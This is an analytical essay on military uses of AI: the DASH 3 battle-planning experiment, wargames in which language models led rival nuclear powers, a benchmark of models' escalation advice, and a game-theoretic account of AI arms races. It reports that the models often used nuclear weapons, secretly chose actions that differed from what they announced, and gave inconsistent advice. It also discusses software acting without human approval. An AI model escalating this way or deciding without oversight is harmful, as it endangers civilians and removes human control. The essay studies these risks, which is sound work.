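The 400-fold figure leaves out the time people need to check the plans. If an officer takes two minutes to check each one, ten plans take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. But a commander may need only one valid plan. If 70 percent are valid, the officer would find one in about three minutes on average, so the software would still save most of the planning time.

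DASH 3 drew operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the AI systems took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. The 97 percent figure needs more scrutiny than the speed because the Air Force scored the plans itself, and Ohlund, who announced the result, also runs the office developing these capabilities. The published accounts do not include the criteria for a "viable and tactically valid" plan or the other systems' scores.

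They also compare the best machine with typical people. If seven equally good systems each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 85 percent chance of being viable, the best of the seven would score about 93 percent on average through luck alone. Such luck could raise the winner's score by several points, but it could not explain a gap of 49 points.

The test conditions may explain more of the AI tools' advantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund said that the organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training, given them an hour to solve problems spanning several kinds of warfare, and put them under stress. Most had experience in air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years of training. People and machines both received about 20 pages of documents, and the people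 often forgot or misremembered what they had read. Experienced staff working on familiar systems would probably have done better. But war also brings unfamiliar problems and little time, so the conditions were not unrealistic.

The 20 pages included the "commander's intent", a statement of what the commander wants to achieve. Participants had to find ways to reach a goal, and the evaluators asked whether the plans would work, so the evaluation did not test judgment in the strict sense. Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that could approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and needs for refuelling and other support. Software can list the routes and estimate the risks, but whether the target is worth a 5 percent chance of losing the crew depends on values that a commander has to supply or the software has to get from somewhere else.

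Even so, DASH 3 casts doubt on whether planning belongs under human-machine teaming, where Goldfarb and Lindsay place it. Staff whose own plans were viable only 48 percent of the time may not be good at checking a system whose plans are viable 97 percent of the time. Checking could still help because the software can quickly replace a rejected plan. Suppose reviewers catch half of the bad plans and wrongly reject a tenth of the good ones. If three of 100 plans were bad, they would pass about 87 good plans and one or two bad ones. The viable share would rise only from 97 to about 98 percent, but the software could replace the ten wrongly rejected plans in a minute.

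Later experiments have added little evidence on quality. In *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026), Ohlund reports that a follow-up in May 2026 also showed much faster decisions, though the data were still being analysed. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later round in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew, but gives no scores comparing people with machines. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and that making courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

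### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also asked language models to decide how far a country should go in a crisis. Values matter much more in such decisions than in matching weapons to targets.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against a copy of itself as two.

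Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 12 of its 14 games, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war only once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made an already extreme choice worse. Even when losing, the models at most reduced the violence, and none chose any of the eight concessions on offer.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Some of this may reflect the rules more than the model's values. A player who is sure to lose at a fixed turn has little to gain from holding back, and every game ended with a winner, so the rules already defined much of what counted as success. Payne did not have people play the same game, but he cites an earlier wargame about a US-China crisis in which language models were significantly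 more aggressive than national security experts.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of whole games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat, or nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

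Nuclear use was therefore rare in one study and common in the other. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a 2 percent chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of games. He found 64 to 86 percent, so repetition alone doesn't explain the difference. His models also faced an escalating opponent, which a single question cannot reproduce, and the two studies used different models and scenarios. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, so the numbers may not describe today's systems.

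The second study is more useful for its evidence on consistency. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The models also chose nuclear options more often on behalf of North Korea (31 percent of answers) than the United States (10 percent), which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

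A model can be consistent without having good judgment. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often. The study has no human baseline, and experts might disagree with one another just as much. But an officer who asks a model once can't see that the answer might have been different a minute later.

### Whether general AI can do without curated data

The AI systems in DASH 3 worked from 20 pages of guidance and weapons spreadsheets rather than thousands of labelled examples. The best system still benefited from extensive preparation. Ohlund said that its developers had "normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written material into a form the software could use. An AI agent could now do much of that work. But it could not confirm that the spreadsheets matched the real performance of an enemy's missiles, and the experiment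 used unclassified approximations of the real figures. Cleaning and organizing data is therefore much easier to automate than finding out whether it is true.

A capable system could also gather its own information, for example by sending a drone back for a second look. With the drone crew's original payoffs, striking at once is worth −2 on average and holding fire −8. A second look would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average if it always showed whether the truck was a launcher and the truck could not get away in the meantime. If the truck might escape, a second look would still be better than striking at once as long as the chance of escape was below about 63 percent. A commander who values the farmer's death at −100 should take the second look however likely the truck is to escape.

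Software can do these sums and send the drone without human approval. It then chooses which data to collect, a choice Goldfarb and Lindsay expected people to keep making. But it cannot do the sums without a value for the farmer's death, so a system that gathers its own data still needs judgment, and earlier in the decision cycle.

Some information would be unavailable to even the best system. Brenner lists spoofing by an enemy's AI as one obstacle to avoiding surprise, and he does not expect AI to stop governments from distorting intelligence for political reasons. A general system might notice that a report had been altered to please a minister, but it could not make the minister accept the correction.

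### Whose judgment a model carries

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department disputed who may decide what a military model is used for. Anthropic supplied Claude on terms that ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the two limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a military supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. The attack on Iran, in which American planners used Claude, began the day after Trump's order.

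Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for the two limits. He argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection about prediction that better models could overcome. His objection to mass surveillance was that it was incompatible with democratic values, which is a judgment in the strict sense and would apply even to a model that never made mistakes. The department said that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, and that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits.

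Each side had a reasonable objection to the other. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and a commander cannot easily plan around a supplier's conditions. But "any lawful purpose" also leaves much to judgment, because the law allows many strikes that a careful commander would not order.

A developer's values reach the battlefield through training as well as contracts, because training gives each model its own tendencies, whatever the contract allows. When Jensen and colleagues compared their eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs differed significantly on escalation. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Among the American models, Llama recommended conventional force most often and Claude never recommended nuclear use.

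Switching suppliers, or updating a model from the same supplier, can therefore change the advice officers receive, even if the old and new models predict equally well. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule for deploying new models, the advice on escalation could change without any officer deciding that it should, unless someone measures each model's tendencies before deployment.

The people who write a model's standing instructions and the officers who question it also shape its answers, as the experiments with added sentences show. When software ranks targets, the ranking therefore combines the values of its developers, buyers and users, in proportions that none of them knows. It is misleading in practice to say that a model "has no judgment", because its advice depends on a weighting of values that the commander may not have chosen.

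### What might remain human

People may keep a lasting role because they hold the authority to decide. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a president who always approves the software's top-ranked option keeps that authority while contributing nothing to the choice. Erskine and Miller stress that existing AI systems, which are not superhuman, can already influence whether a state goes to war.

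Accountability seems harder to transfer. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research, argues that humans must keep ultimate authority in military operations because nobody can delegate accountability for irreversible harm. That is a good reason for a law or policy, but it does not imply that a human would decide better or that governments will keep people involved. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, people hand some decisions to machines even when human input would improve the result, and the second phase of In the Moment aims to delegate decisions with no human overseeing them.

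Accountability could improve decisions if people who must answer for mistakes take more care to avoid them. This requires someone to investigate mistakes and act on the findings, which has been slow to happen in the case of the Minab school. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that faster targeting may make human judgment "procedural rather than reflective", with people signing off on decisions without thinking about them.

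Lindsay himself argues that war still needs human judgment because machines do not care. He quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn", and adds that only humans are resolved to kill and die. Commanders who may lose their own soldiers have a reason to take an order seriously. However, a machine can weigh an outcome without caring about it, just as a written rule of engagement can protect a hospital without caring about the patients. The better evidence for Lindsay's view is that the weight a model gives to an outcome is so easily disturbed. A commander who cared about civilian deaths might still be inconsistent, but would be less likely to forget the aim of the war because of one stray sentence.

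The claim that people are better in situations without precedent has become weaker. It was plausible when software could do only what its training examples covered. In DASH 3, unfamiliar problems reduced people's performance more than the best machine's, though both had documents describing the weapons and aims. A war can also be new in ways that no document covers, such as an ally changing sides. People have no data on such events either, and many leaders have misread them. It is not known whether people or general AI would handle them better, but experiments like DASH could test this by changing the commander's intent or withdrawing part of the briefing halfway through.

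Disputed values are the strongest reason to think human judgment will still be needed. In the earlier example, two allies value a farmer's death at −50 and −100. Software can copy either ally, take the average, or predict which compromise both would sign. A good prediction may even help them agree. But voters and soldiers accept a compromise partly because people they recognize as their representatives made it, and greater accuracy would not give software that standing. This argument supports a continuing role for political leaders, senior commanders, and the parliaments that hold them to account. It gives much less support to Goldfarb and Lindsay's forecast that judgment will spread through the ranks. A corporal applying values that others have settled is predicting what they would want, and software may learn to do that too.

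Anyone defending human judgment has to define the term in advance. If "judgment" came to mean whatever machines cannot yet do, it would always be human by definition, and the claim that AI makes it more valuable could never be proved wrong. The strict sense avoids this problem because it names a task that software could turn out to do well.

A commander who delegates already relies on subordinates to predict what the commander would want in situations nobody discussed, and to act on it. Researchers could give a commander 100 hard cases and plenty of time to decide them, then ask both the commander's deputies and an AI system to predict the answers. If the system predicted better than deputies who had served with the commander for a year, it would be hard to argue that applying the commander's values still required a person, though setting those values might still require one.

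In practice, the choice between human judgment and AI may be less stark. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces should consider how well people and machines work together under uncertainty, not only how reliable the model is, and that command structures should preserve human judgment. His approach makes sense as long as people contribute something the software lacks, so a well-designed headquarters would have to keep checking that they do.

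### How more reliable AI can start a race

General AI would affect rivalry between states even if people kept control of the goals, because it could make errors less damaging. In the earlier game, both governments waited when the gain from speed, *a*, was 2 and the damage from errors, *e*, was 3.

Suppose better AI cuts *e* from 3 to 1. If its rival waits, a government now gets 2 − 1 = 1 by deploying and 0 by waiting. If its rival deploys, it gets −1 by deploying and −2 by waiting. Both governments therefore deploy, the gains from speed cancel out, and each gets −1. When *e* was 3, the harm from errors kept both from deploying and each got 0, so more reliable AI has started a race that leaves both worse off.

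| Cost of errors (*e*), with *a* = 2 | What both governments do | Result for each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Wait | 0 |
| 1.9 | Deploy | −1.9 |
| 1 | Deploy | −1 |
| 0 | Deploy | 0 |

In this game, the result is worst at an intermediate level of reliability, just after *e* falls below *a*, when AI is good enough to tempt both governments not to wait but still makes many mistakes. Further improvement reduces the loss, and if errors disappeared, both would be as well off as if they had waited.

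People outside the two governments can also be worse off. In the earlier version of the game, each side's errors did harm worth 5 to civilians elsewhere. If errors become a third as damaging and this harm falls in proportion, each side does harm worth about 1.7. The total is about 3.3, compared with zero when both governments waited. More people die, even though each system is safer, because both sides now use one.

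General AI could also raise *a*. If software supplied judgment as well as prediction, a force could strike without waiting for human reviewers, and a rival that kept its reviewers would be slower. The need for human judgment would then no longer hold governments back just when they were most tempted to do without it.

Governments act on their own estimates of *e*, which may be wrong. If leaders on both sides believe they will lose 1 from errors when they will actually lose 3, both deploy and each gets −3. A score of 97 percent on plans for goals that someone else set could encourage that mistake, because it leaves out the harm from pursuing the wrong goal.
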